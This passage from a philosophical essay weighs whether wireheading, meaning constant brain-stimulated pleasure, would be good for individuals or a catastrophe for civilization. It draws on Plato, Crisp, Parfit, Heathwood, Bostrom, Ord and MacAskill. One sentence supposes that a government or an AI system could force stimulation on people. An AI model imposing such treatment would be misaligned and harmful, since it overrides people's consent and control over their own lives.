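The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. There is little evidence for the third, which is a claim about brains, because nobody has kept a healthy person in intense pleasure for years. That premise would be false if stimulation shortened life too much, so a hedonist should recommend the electrode only when a reliable caretaker is available.

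The first premise comes from the classical utilitarians. Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick equated a person's welfare with happiness, and happiness with pleasure and the absence of pain (Sumner 1992, *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*). Smart resisted equating happiness with pleasure and the absence of pain when he hesitated to call his electrode operators happy.

Sumner also finds two accounts of pleasure in their work. In the first, all pleasures share a feeling of pleasantness, which an electrode might produce by itself. In the second, they share only that the person likes or wants the experience while having it. Parfit prefers the second because he cannot find any feeling common to quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy. He calls the resulting theory preference-hedonism.

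For preference-hedonists, the most euphoric life is not necessarily the best one. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On Parfit's account, that preference made thinking in torment the better state of mind for him. An electrode that produced euphoria would improve the life of someone like Freud only if it also changed what he wanted to experience.

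The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp has given one of the fullest modern defences of hedonism. In a workshop draft, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp, 2003), he accepted the preference account of enjoyment, provided the person wants the experience because of how it feels. In the published version (Crisp, 2006), he instead defended the older view that enjoyment has its own feeling tone. In both versions he replied to Nozick's experience machine and to the complaint that hedonism is a philosophy fit for pigs.

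Crisp concedes in the draft that most people recoil from the idea that a life of fake achievements could be as good for someone as a real life that feels the same. He tries to explain this reaction without giving up hedonism. He argues that people who pursue knowledge, achievement and friendship for their own sake usually enjoy themselves more than people who aim at enjoyment, so it is useful to treat these things as goals. Our ancestors also probably rewarded the most successful hunters and gatherers with food and status, and children learn to admire whatever others admire.

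The first explanation gives people no reason to refuse an electrode, because someone who could get more pleasure by pursuing it directly would no longer need the habit of valuing other things. The second explanation might also cast doubt on pleasure, which evolved because it helped our ancestors survive. Crisp replies that the value of pleasure seems to depend less on other people's opinions than the value of other things does, since people in every culture have sought pleasure. Its appeal across cultures is a good reason to think pleasure is valuable, but a much weaker reason to think that only pleasure is.

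Crisp's last argument concerns a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and acts virtuously, but enjoys none of it. He doubts that her life has any value for her. Parfit had already described a way to share this doubt and still reject hedonism. The value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts, so knowledge without enjoyment and enjoyment without knowledge might each be worth little, while enjoying knowledge is worth a great deal. Crisp's example supports the claim that a good life needs pleasure, but a defender of wireheading has to show that pleasure is enough.

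### Plato's mollusc

An early objection to a life of pure pleasure appears in Plato's *Philebus*. Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would like to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without intelligence, memory, knowledge or true opinion. Without true opinion, Protarchus would not realize that he was enjoying himself. Without memory he could not recall past pleasures, and without the ability to calculate he could not predict future ones. Socrates says this would be the life of a mollusc or an oyster, and Protarchus admits that the argument has left him speechless.

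Socrates and Protarchus agree that the good must be sufficient, so a life that contains it should need nothing more. The argument depends on this test. Socrates also applies it to a life of wisdom without any pleasure or pain, and Protarchus rejects that life too. They agree that everyone would prefer a life that mixes pleasure and wisdom, and conclude that neither is the good.

A hedonist can explain most of this preference. Memory and expectation give people pleasure, so people are right to want them in an ordinary life. Under peak stimulation they could add no more pleasure, and a caretaker could do the planning. Someone can also enjoy something without having an opinion about it, as a baby seems to enjoy milk. If Socrates means that the mollusc is not aware of its pleasure at all, it feels no pleasure, and the hedonist can agree that its life is worthless.

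The hedonist still has to explain why Protarchus would be wrong to want his mind back for its own sake. He can say that Protarchus judges the mollusc's life by the tastes of a thinking man, but the hedonist judges it as a thinking man too, and neither has lived as a mollusc.

Most designs for wireheading would not turn people into molluscs. Heath's patients could talk, remember and compare one button with another while they stimulated themselves. Plato's objection applies much more directly to hedonium, matter designed to feel pleasure and do nothing else.

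### Haydn and the oyster

In 1997, Crisp turned Plato's oyster into a harder problem for hedonists. He imagined an angel offering a soul in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, popular and cheerful and will die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which will feel only mild sensual pleasure, like that of a person floating very drunk in a warm bath, but will live as long as the soul likes.

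If pleasure simply adds up, an oyster that lives long enough will have more of it than Haydn. Suppose Haydn has 100 units of pleasure a year, or 7,700 over his life, and the oyster has a tenth of a unit a year. The oyster would pass Haydn's total after 77,000 years. A wireheaded person with 200 units a year would pass it in less than 39. Someone who thinks no length of life could make up for what the oyster lacks would have to explain why greater intensity could.

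Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who know both kinds are the best judges. Crisp develops this with the example of a woman who has enjoyed an ice-cold lemonade and a first reading of *Pride and Prejudice*. She may say that no amount of lemonade would match the novel, because she enjoyed its wit, its sentences and its characters. Crisp's hedonist agrees that these qualities make her enjoyment more valuable, but holds that only the enjoyment is good for her.

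Critics have long suspected that judging pleasures by quality introduces a second value without acknowledging it. E. F. Carritt compared it to saying that one cares only about money, so long as it is honest money. Saunders (2010), in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, replies that someone might choose a glass of excellent wine over a bottle of bad wine and still care only about wine. On Saunders's reading of Mill, people usually trade quality against quantity, and only an extreme difference in quality makes quantity irrelevant.

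The comparison with wine works for a hedonist only if the better quality shows up in the experience. In that case, engineers could aim for quality too, and try to produce the enjoyment of *Pride and Prejudice* without the book. But Saunders thinks that by "pleasures" Mill probably meant enjoyable activities, not the feelings they cause, and no electrode could supply the pleasure of reading in that sense. However, someone who values the activity itself has largely given up the hedonism that makes wireheading attractive.

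Crisp then changes the story so that the angel offers to alter the soul's desires. The soul would want the oyster's life far more strongly than Haydn's and, once it was an oyster, would strongly want the experience it was having. Crisp thinks a hedonist must accept that this oyster's life could be better than Haydn's. His hedonist can therefore tell people as they are now to choose Haydn's life, but cannot object to an operation that would make them prefer the oyster's. Civilizational wireheading would probably involve changing people's desires in this way.

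### Desires that one can always satisfy

Desire theorists can value things a person never experiences. Parfit describes one version, the Success Theory, which counts all of a person's desires about his own life. On this theory, a father who wants to be a good parent does badly if his mistakes ruin his children's lives, even if he never finds out. If stimulation made him neglect them, that would harm him too, however contented he felt.

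But stimulation also creates desires that it can satisfy immediately. Parfit shows why this matters with an imaginary drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but becomes very painful if you do not satisfy it within an hour. You have a lifetime supply. The dose gives you no pleasure or pain, and the rest of your day is unchanged.

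One way to measure how well your life is going is to add up the desires you satisfy and subtract those you don't, weighting each by its strength. Suppose you are an addict who satisfies a craving of strength 100 every morning, while your wish not to be an addict, of strength 5, goes unsatisfied each day. You gain 95 a day, or about 1.4 million over 40 years, so by this measure the person who addicted you has made your life go much better. A stimulator that created and satisfied a new craving every second would score even higher.

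Parfit finds this absurd and proposes counting only "global" desires, which concern a life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to be free of the drug. You form both preferences knowing about the morning cravings, so he does not count the cravings again.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends adding up fulfilled desires. He finds it hard to imagine someone who strongly wants something, knows it is happening, still wants it as it happens, and yet gets no pleasure from it. If the injections are pleasant, he argues, the "addict" is like someone who craves coffee every morning and always has some. He also thinks the word "addiction" biases readers, because it normally implies distress or harm.

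Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking makes Parfit's case easier to imagine. Heathwood could reply that wanting without liking is a bare drive, not a desire in the sense that matters, and he does say that pleasure and desire go together in only one sense of "desire". But if bare drives do not count, satisfying them does not improve a life, so Heathwood would agree with Parfit about anyone who presses a button without enjoying it.

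Asking about whole lives gives a clear answer for Portenoy's patient, because her pleas for rationing were a judgement about how her life was going, while her later demands for the device were cravings. The answer is less clear when stimulation changes the judgement too. Parfit holds that we should consider the preferences a person would have in each of the lives open to him, and that a much stronger preference in one of them can settle which is better. If a man would be mildly glad to have stayed active but overwhelmingly glad to have plugged in, Parfit's approach favours plugging in, even though engineers could have made sure that he would be so glad.

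Heathwood addresses this in an example he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you to a city you dislike, with new friends and a new career that do not appeal to you, and you can never go back. He will also give you a pill that gradually makes you want all of it and stop missing your old life. Heathwood would refuse, and does not think refusing is irrational, but he concludes that the new life would be better for him because it would satisfy more of the desires he would then have. Judging every option by present desires would also have the odd result that you could never benefit from trying an unfamiliar dish you would turn out to love, if you did not want it beforehand.

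A wireheaded life could be another case like Brand-New Life, except that the stimulation itself would change the person's desires, as the pill does in that case. Desire theorists who follow Heathwood may therefore have to say that stimulation would be good for almost anyone, provided that it changed their desires thoroughly enough. Many people take cases like this as a reason to reject desire theories. John Rawls gives the example of a man whose greatest wish is to count blades of grass, and Parfit adds that this man could have made great progress in useful mathematics if he had wanted to.

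### Which goods would go missing?

An objective-list theorist can say what the grass-counter lacks. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives a typical list: pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. Peak stimulation would provide pleasure but damage the others to different degrees.

Achievement would suffer most, because a person who no longer pursues anything cannot succeed at anything. He would keep the knowledge he already had but have little reason to learn more. He would lose less contact with reality than someone in Nozick's experience machine, since the electrode does not deceive him, but he would take little part in the world he saw. Friendship would survive in a reduced form. He might help a sick friend out of habit or principle, but he would feel as good while the friend was ill as when the friend recovered. An adult who chose stimulation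 and could stop would keep some autonomy, while a child who got an implant at birth would never have had a choice.

These losses do not by themselves make the life a bad one, because pleasure is on the list too. Whether the life is good overall depends largely on how the theorist weighs the goods and on what the person had before. Someone with severe depression may be too unwell to work, see friends or take an interest in anything, and so has little of the other goods to lose. An objective-list theorist might therefore recommend stimulation to that person and advise a healthy person against it.

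Parfit ends his essay with a stricter view, which philosophers now usually call the hybrid theory. On this view, a person's good consists of having things like knowledge, love and rational activity while strongly wanting them. Pleasure in almost anything else would be worth little or nothing. A hybrid theorist could welcome stimulation as a relief from suffering but would see little benefit in increasing it beyond that.

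Pearce's gradients of well-being would preserve most of the list, because they are meant to keep people active. Friendship is the hardest case. Suppose a woman's mood is normally 9 out of 10 and drops to 7 when her closest friend dies. She still feels good that day. Some people would say she did not really love her friend, because grief is part of love. Others would judge her love by whether she cared for him, misses him and would give up a great deal to have him back. By that standard, her friendship was complete, and the absence of pain was no loss to either of them.

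### When every problem is solved

The comparison so far has been with an active life in a world that needs people to act, but a society with a caretaker good enough to keep everyone wireheaded might not need them to. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that people develop superintelligent AI safely and govern it well, and that human labour then becomes obsolete. He calls the result "post-instrumentality", a condition in which nobody's efforts serve any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, points out that this goes further than the end of paid work, because AI could do almost anything better than a person could, including improving that person.

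Haydn's life looks far better than the oyster's partly because he changed the course of music. If a machine could write a better symphony on request, a composer in the solved world would give up less by switching on the electrode than Haydn would have, so the objective-list case against wireheading would be weaker there.

Bostrom proposes five defences against emptiness in such a world. People could feel intense pleasure. They could have rich experiences, perhaps with enhanced minds that enjoyed natural beauty or quantum physics more deeply. They could do things worth doing for their own sake. They could set themselves "artificial purposes", goals that nobody needs them to reach. The Independent gives the example of climbing Mount Everest, which has no inherent point but means a great deal to the people who do it. Finally, other people could need something from them in particular, such as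 a handmade gift, which can express a feeling that a better gift from a factory would not.

Peak stimulation would provide only the pleasure. A society with gradients of pleasure could have all five, and the last seems the least vulnerable to competition from machines. A machine could make a better scarf than your daughter, but not one that came from her. Artificial purposes are more doubtful, since a person who invented a goal can drop it when it gets hard. This does not seem to trouble people much, since millions still care about winning at chess even though computers have beaten the best human players since 1997.

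Someone might try to produce the sense of purpose directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls this "wireheaded-meaning" and observes that people often describe a drug trip or a mystical vision as the most meaningful experience of their lives. A hedonist would see nothing wrong with it. An objective-list theorist would object that a life can feel meaningful without being meaningful, just as a person can feel sure of an answer and be wrong.

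### Boredom

Even people who accept that constant pleasure is good may suspect that it would become tedious. Bernard Williams made the best-known argument of this kind in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay about a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir that has kept her 42 years old for three centuries. She has become cold and indifferent, everything seems the same to her, and she refuses another dose and dies.

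Williams argued that categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give us reason to go on living. Other desires, like the wish for a comfortable old age, depend on the assumption that we will be alive. A person with a fixed character would eventually satisfy his categorical desires or lose them. If his character kept changing so that he always had new ones, it would be unclear why he should care now about the stranger he would become.

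John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that many pleasures are repeatable. People do not permanently tire of good meals, music or sex if they can space them out and mix them with other things. This is a strong defence of a long and varied life, but a weaker one of wireheading, which would give a person one pleasure without a break.

His defenders can say that boredom is a process in the brain and that engineers could remove it. The blogger Daniel S. Smith, writing about *Deep Utopia*, mentions a friend of Bostrom's who never seems bored because he is interested in so many subjects and writes papers on them, but a person whose boredom circuit no longer worked could be just as happy staring at a wall for a century. Williams had anticipated this sort of defence. He thought boredom can be a correct reaction to how little one's surroundings offer, so a person who is never bored may not be noticing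 or reflecting enough.

Hedonists need not accept that. For them boredom is bad only because it is unpleasant, so a brain without it loses only a source of discomfort. Williams's point matters to people who think a life should contain things worth being interested in. But it gives them no reason to keep the unpleasant feeling if something else, such as a small dip in pleasure on Pearce's gradients, could prompt a person to move on.

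### Does the same bliss count twice?

Suppose a person's brain replays the best hour of his life, exactly, for 80 years. He forgets each replay and never gets bored. Has he had about 700,000 hours of bliss, or only one?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) discusses the closely related problem of whether two brains in exactly the same state produce two experiences or one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. He defends Duplication by arguing that if Unification were true, making an exact copy of a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, so nobody would have a hedonistic reason to avoid making the copy.

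Bostrom's second argument against Unification starts from current evidence that the universe may well be infinite. If it is, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nothing we did could add any pain or pleasure. Your brain might even start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, because it had reached a state that had never occurred anywhere else, and stop two minutes later. Bostrom finds this incredible, and he seems to be right.

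The same reasoning covers a single brain that repeats itself, since Unification applies to brain states at different times as well as different places. If Duplication is right, the man in the loop has had about 700,000 hours of experience. To conclude that each hour was as good for him as the first, we must also assume that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. *Well-Being and Time* rejects this assumption, arguing that the value of a period also depends on how its events fit together, as in a story. Hours in a loop do not form a story. But the claim that the repeated hours are worth nothing is harder to accept for a man whose brain replays his worst hour for 80 years, since few people would say that only the first hour was bad for him.

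Parfit's view of long lives raises a similar difficulty. He would choose 50 superb years over an endless life that was barely worth living, and he takes this to show that a life's value is not just the sum of its good days. Heathwood replies by moving from the first life to the second in small steps. He argues that 100 years at 95 per cent of the quality would be better than 50 years at full quality, that 200 years at 95 per cent of that would be better still, and so on. After 20 steps the life lasts about 52 million years at 36 per cent of the original quality, and enough further steps lead to a life barely worth living. Anyone who prefers the 50 years must say which step made things worse. Heathwood thinks that none did, and that people are bad at imagining enormous lengths of time.

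Bostrom's paper also bears on how a caretaker could multiply pleasure. Bostrom assumes that a suitable computer could be conscious, and imagines splitting each of its wires and components lengthwise with insulation. This makes two computers running the same mind, with two streams of experience. If an engineer instead doubled each component but rejoined the signals after every one, there would still be one stream, because neither set of parts could run the mind alone. So a caretaker that built thicker or more redundant circuits would not necessarily produce more bliss.

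The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the length of an experience should be measured by the clock or by how long it seems to the person having it. If how long it seems is what matters, and days of unvarying bliss seem to pass in moments, a century of wireheading might contain much less than a century of pleasure.

### Where the theories agree

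The table applies the main theories to three possible lives.

| Life | Hedonism | Adding up satisfied desires | Preferences about whole lives | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive pressing without pleasure | Worthless, or bad if it causes distress | Good, if every satisfied craving counts | Bad for anyone who would rather be free | Bad |
| Constant peak pleasure and little else | Best, if the pleasure lasts | Good, if the person keeps wanting it | Depends on whether stimulation changes his preferences | Has pleasure but lacks most other goods |
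| Gradients with an active life | Nearly as good as the peak | Good | Good for most people | Good |

Compulsion without pleasure is bad for a person on almost all of these theories. Only the adding-up view can count it as a benefit, and most people would see that as a fault in the view. Real cases are worse than Parfit's imaginary one. Portenoy's patient was distressed, and her compulsion frustrated many of her other desires, so her life had become worse on any of these theories. On all of them, it is also good to relieve severe and lasting suffering when the person keeps their abilities, which is what doctors hope to do for depressed patients.

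The disagreement is mainly about constant peak pleasure for healthy people. Someone unsure which theory is right could weight each theory's scores by how likely they think it is to be true. Suppose a hedonist gives peak stimulation 100 points and gradients of pleasure 95, while an objective-list theorist gives them 20 and 90. Gradients are then the better choice unless the person is more than about 93 per cent sure of hedonism. These scores are invented, and philosophers dispute whether points from different theories can go on one scale. But the result doesn't depend much on the exact figures, because the hedonist rates gradients only slightly below peak stimulation, while the objective-list theorist rates peak stimulation far below gradients.

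The choice would be much closer if gradients proved impossible to build. If a hedonist gave ordinary life 50 points and an objective-list theorist gave it 70, peak stimulation would have the higher expected value for anyone more than 50% confident in hedonism.

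## Would it be an existential catastrophe?

A hedonist and a pluralist, who thinks that pleasure is only one of several good things, can disagree about whether a single wireheaded person has a good life, but little depends on who is right. If the choice is whether all of humanity should live that way permanently, a mistake by either of them could lose most of the future's potential value.

Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" gives the usual definition of an existential risk: one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe happens when such a risk comes true. Under the second half of the definition, a society of healthy, contented people could count as an existential catastrophe if it had permanently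 lost the chance of something much better.

Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes. One is extinction, which is how Smart's neglectful operators end. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them. A society that took up electrodes early and stopped inventing things would have stagnated. One that first built a perfect caretaker and then withdrew into pleasure could count as flawed realisation, but only if its condition were both dismal, which depends on what is valuable, and irremediable, which depends on whether people could still change course.

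### Would the residents want it?

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a world in which civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He calls it undesired if none of the people living there want it, enforced if only some do, and desired if most do. Wireheading could be any of the three.

A world nobody wants could last. EA Forum's *Dystopia* illustrates this with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander. Everyone must give themselves painful electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either rule. They all hate the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop.

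Wireheading could trap people with less violence. Suppose stimulation is worth 5 to each person and ordinary life is worth 2 + 6*s*, where *s* is the share of people still living it. While everyone is outside, ordinary life is worth 8 and nobody wants to plug in. If more than half the population plugs in, life outside becomes worth less than 5, the rest have a reason to follow, and everyone ends up with 5. They would all be better off leaving together, but nobody gains by leaving alone. They would mind this only if the stimulation left them able to regret it, as a device that mainly increased wanting might.

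A government or an AI system could also force stimulation on people. The usual examples of enforced dystopias are George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and, on a smaller scale, North Korea, where rulers have to keep suppressing people who would like to leave. Wireheading might need force only once, because someone who fought against the operation might fight just as hard an hour later to keep the device. Ord's categories depend on what the residents want, which the rulers would control in this case. A survey of residents would suggest an enforced dystopia the day before the operation and a desired one the day after.

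It is harder to say whether a future that its residents endorse can be a dystopia. Bostrom has described one that seems to qualify, in which a civilization hands more and more of its work to uploads or AI systems that turn out not to be conscious. These systems may insist that their lives are worth living, but they experience nothing. This example does not settle the case of wireheading, because wireheaded people do have experiences.

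Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that most people since the beginning of agriculture have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other serious wrongs, and that these often did not seem wrong at the time, even to the victims. They add that future people could engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with very mediocre lives. These cases show that people can accept a bad arrangement, but not that wireheading is one, since slaves suffered in ways that a hedonist would recognise as bad.

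People's endorsement of their way of life is better evidence that it is good if they would withdraw it when things were going badly. Suppose you think a way of life is equally likely to be good or bad, and its members would endorse it 90 per cent of the time if it were good and 30 per cent of the time if it were bad. Their endorsement should then raise your confidence that it is good to 75 per cent. People under peak stimulation would endorse their way of life either way, so their endorsement should leave you at 50 per cent. A hedonist can accept this because, on his view, their pleasure makes their lives good whether or not they endorse them.

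### Success, or a waste of nearly everything

Smart's pure hedonist would call a well-run society of electrode operators the goal of human striving. But a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, might think that society far too small. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could affect. If value grows in proportion to the resources used, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, and a blissful society around a single star would achieve far less. For the same reason, classical utilitarians might call it a dystopia if everyone permanently lived like today's most privileged people. To them, the difference between a wireheaded Earth and a busy, happy one would be tiny compared with the value that either would fail to create.

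Hedonists might also worry that the society had settled for a poor kind of pleasure. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the very best experiences are probably far better than almost all others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they doubt he meant it literally. In one survey they cite, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such memories are a rough measure, but they suggest that a society could stop well short of the best. If people wireheaded too early, settling for the first pleasant electrode site they found and then losing interest in research, they might never discover a much greater pleasure.

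A future can fall far short of the best possible one without being bleak. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that his way of scoring futures can make one with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value sound barren or hollow. Today's world without any of its harm or pain might score no higher, yet most people would think it wonderful.

Some people care more about ending pain than about the total amount of pleasure. Pearce, interviewed by Joy in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), calls himself a negative utilitarian. He says that all that ethically matters is preventing and finally abolishing experience below "hedonic zero", the point where experience turns unpleasant. Happiness counts only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. He still wants to engineer superhuman bliss, because it would also remove disappointment,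 boredom and any regret that life was not better. Unlike a classical utilitarian, he sees no duty to destroy a blissful civilization to turn its matter into something that feels even more pleasure.

Critics object that if only suffering matters, destroying the world would solve the problem. Pearce says he has no such plan, but he thinks non-existence would have been better than life as evolution has made it. His position also fits badly with Bostrom's definition, since a painless extinction of every suffering creature would destroy nothing he thinks ethically important.

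Given Pearce's priorities, whether wireheading would be a catastrophe depends largely on when it happened. He expects suffering to last for several more centuries, and has predicted that the last unpleasant experience will occur in some obscure sea creature, after people have rewritten the genes of other species. If people wireheaded themselves before then and lost interest in everything else, animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them. If they waited until suffering had ended everywhere and could not return, a wireheaded society would lose nothing that he regards as ethically essential, though he would still prefer a society with gradients of well-being.

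Pluralists would object to civilizational wireheading whenever it happened. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, that future might lose almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, a future full of achievement, friendship and art might waste an enormous amount of resources that could have supported happiness machines. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option that is great on most reasonable moral views.

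They explain why one mistake could be so costly with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the factors are happiness, autonomy, knowledge and variety. A wireheaded society might score 1 for happiness, 0.2 for autonomy, 0.2 for knowledge and 0.1 for variety, which gives

1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004

If a society's value is the product of its scores on four factors, one of them happiness, a society that scored 0.8 on all four would get about 0.41, a hundred times the wireheaded society's score, despite being less happy. A society that did very well on everything else but had almost no happiness would also score close to zero. With five factors, each independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future would score about 0.03.

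*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the model for leaving out futures that are worse than nothing. A population that pressed its buttons compulsively and in distress could be one, but the model can't represent it because a product of positive numbers is never negative. A hedonist would object that the model, like the formula Smart suggested for Mill, assumes that pleasure is worthless without other goods, which hedonists deny.

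Someone who assigned wireheading a low value might still not call it a catastrophe if the alternatives were bad enough. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define the term by a loss of expected value or by a loss of potential, and the two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, the best feasible future has a value of 1, and humanity has a 70 per cent chance of the first and a 30 per cent chance of the second. The expected value of its future is then 0.3. A permanently secure, blissful society worth 0.4 would raise that expected value but end any chance of reaching 1.

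### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

The weighted scores that compared peak stimulation with gradients for one person can also compare whole futures. Suppose someone gives hedonism a 20 per cent chance and pluralism 80 per cent. A hedonist scores a bliss future at 1 and a varied one at 0.1, because the varied one spends most of its resources on things other than pleasure. A pluralist scores the bliss future at 0.05 and the varied one at 1. The expected values are

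bliss: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

varied: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82

The varied future is clearly better at these odds, and the bliss future becomes better only if he is more than about 51 per cent confident in hedonism.

These scores imply choices about risk. Under Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, a pluralist who gives the bliss future 0.05 should prefer a gamble with a 6 per cent chance of the best future and a 94 per cent chance of extinction to a guaranteed bliss future. Many people who dislike the idea of wireheading would refuse that gamble, and those who would refuse it should give the bliss future a higher score.

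There is also a dispute about whether the two theories' scores can go on one scale. On each theory, one future can be better than another by a certain amount, but only in that theory's own units, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Scoring extinction 0 and the best future 1 on both theories assumes that the stakes are equal on each. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because its results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, someone who learned that would have to give theories on which scale matters less than a billionth of their former weight in decisions about a fixed number of people, which seems absurd.

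They find it more plausible to give each theory the same typical spread of scores across possible futures. If the bliss future has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the varied future 49 per cent and extinction 50 per cent, the hedonist scores the two likely futures close to zero, so his scores vary much less than the pluralist's. Making the spreads equal multiplies the weight of his preferences by nearly five, and the bliss future comes out best even with only 20 per cent credence in hedonism.

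Another method is to find something on which the theories agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill use it for theories that set different limits on value, but it can also apply here. A pluralist might agree with the hedonist about what pleasure is worth but think that other goods add much more. If the bliss future is worth 1 to both, the varied one is worth 20 to the pluralist.

| What the two theories are assumed to share | Credence in hedonism above which bliss is better |
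|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 51 per cent |
| The typical spread of scores, if bliss has a 1 per cent chance | 18 per cent |
| The worth of pleasure | 95 per cent |

Nobody has shown which method is right, and Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion from their own comparison.

Dividing the available resources avoids some of this difficulty. If a fifth went to bliss and the rest to varied lives, the hedonist would score the result at 0.28 and the pluralist at 0.81. On the original scale, this averages 0.70, compared with 0.82 for a wholly varied future, so someone who trusted that scale would not divide the resources. But whichever scale is correct, the divided future has more than negligible value under both theories.

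Division works better when the two sides want different things. A hedonist who cares about the total amount of pleasure could leave the whole Milky Way to the pluralists and lose only one 20-billionth of the resources within reach. A pluralist who cared most about Earth and its people would lose little by agreeing. But a pluralist who wanted as many varied lives as possible would have to give up a substantial share of the galaxies, so the bargain would appeal to him much less. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, think that trade between moral views could secure very good outcomes, but that threats could destroy the gains. A group might threaten to create vast suffering unless it got a larger share, and people with Pearce's priorities would find that threat especially hard to refuse.

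Under such a bargain, the hedonists could use their share to make hedonium, if that is possible, and people now alive could carry on with their lives without having to accept stimulation. In civilizational wireheading, by contrast, nearly everyone lives by one view of what is good.

### Contented with it, or contented at the prospect

Smart pointed out that people can judge the same state differently before they enter it and while they are in it. He once rode a cable car up a steep mountain and fervently wished he had never got in. He had known when he bought the ticket that he would soon regret it, but he would have been annoyed if someone had refused to sell him one. The electrode case is the reverse, because we would be displeased today to learn that we had to become electrode operators tomorrow, even if we knew that we would be perfectly contented from then on.

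People who wanted to impose stimulation could promise that everyone would thank them afterwards. They might well be right, but the device would make people grateful whether or not they had benefited. But an earlier refusal can also be mistaken. Someone with severe depression may refuse treatment because he is sure nothing can help, and later be very glad that his doctors persuaded him.

Smart's other example suggests a way to choose between the two judgements. A man hurries to catch a bus to the dentist, then, while the dentist is drilling, wishes he had missed it. Most people would trust his judgement on the way there, and a week later, over his judgement in the chair, where the pain crowds out his other concerns. Intense pleasure might crowd them out too, in which case the best judge of a wireheaded life would be somebody who remembered it well but was no longer under stimulation.

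An adult who had tried stimulation, stopped long enough to think clearly and then chosen to resume would have consented about as fully as people consent to anything. A vote would not be enough, because a majority could impose stimulation on people who had refused it. Even if every adult chose to enter, the last ones might have little real choice once life outside had lost its value.

### Who speaks for later generations?

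The founders would be a tiny minority of the people affected. At 100 million births a year, 100 trillion people would be born into the society over a million years, or about 12,500 for each of the 8 billion founders.

People born into a wireheading society could not agree to it in advance, but children today cannot agree to their lives in advance either. Parents choose a child's language, religion and diet, and bring the child into a life that will include some pain. Pearce thinks having children who will suffer is already a serious wrong, and that pleasure misleads people into doing it. If it is wrong to decide for people who cannot consent, then ordinary parenthood is wrong as well as wireheading.

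An imaginary vote among the unborn would not help either, because the upbringing we imagined for them would determine the result. They would approve of stimulation after a wireheaded upbringing, but most would probably refuse it after an ordinary one, as most people do now.

The two upbringings differ in how easily a person can change course later. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a right to an open future, meaning that parents should not close off choices the child could make as an adult. A person with an ordinary upbringing can take up stimulation at 25, but one who has had an implant since birth may lack the skills, friendships and desires that would make stopping a real option.

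Waiting also prolongs suffering. But a hedonist who expects a million years of bliss has the same reason as Bostrom's utilitarian to put safety ahead of speed. A century's delay is worthwhile to him if it gives better than a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding a mistake that would ruin the rest, such as choosing a device that produces wanting without liking. This argument does not justify leaving people in agony now, because doctors can offer stimulation to those who need it most without committing everyone else.

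Bostrom makes a similar case for keeping options open in his 2013 paper. Because people are so uncertain about their ultimate aims, he thinks they should preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* describes MacAskill's "viatopia" as a temporary state of society that could guide itself towards a near-best future. A society of people at constant peak pleasure would be a very poor viatopia, since they would have little reason to look for anything better. A society where people still felt gradients of pleasure might do much better.

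### Would sober reviews be enough?

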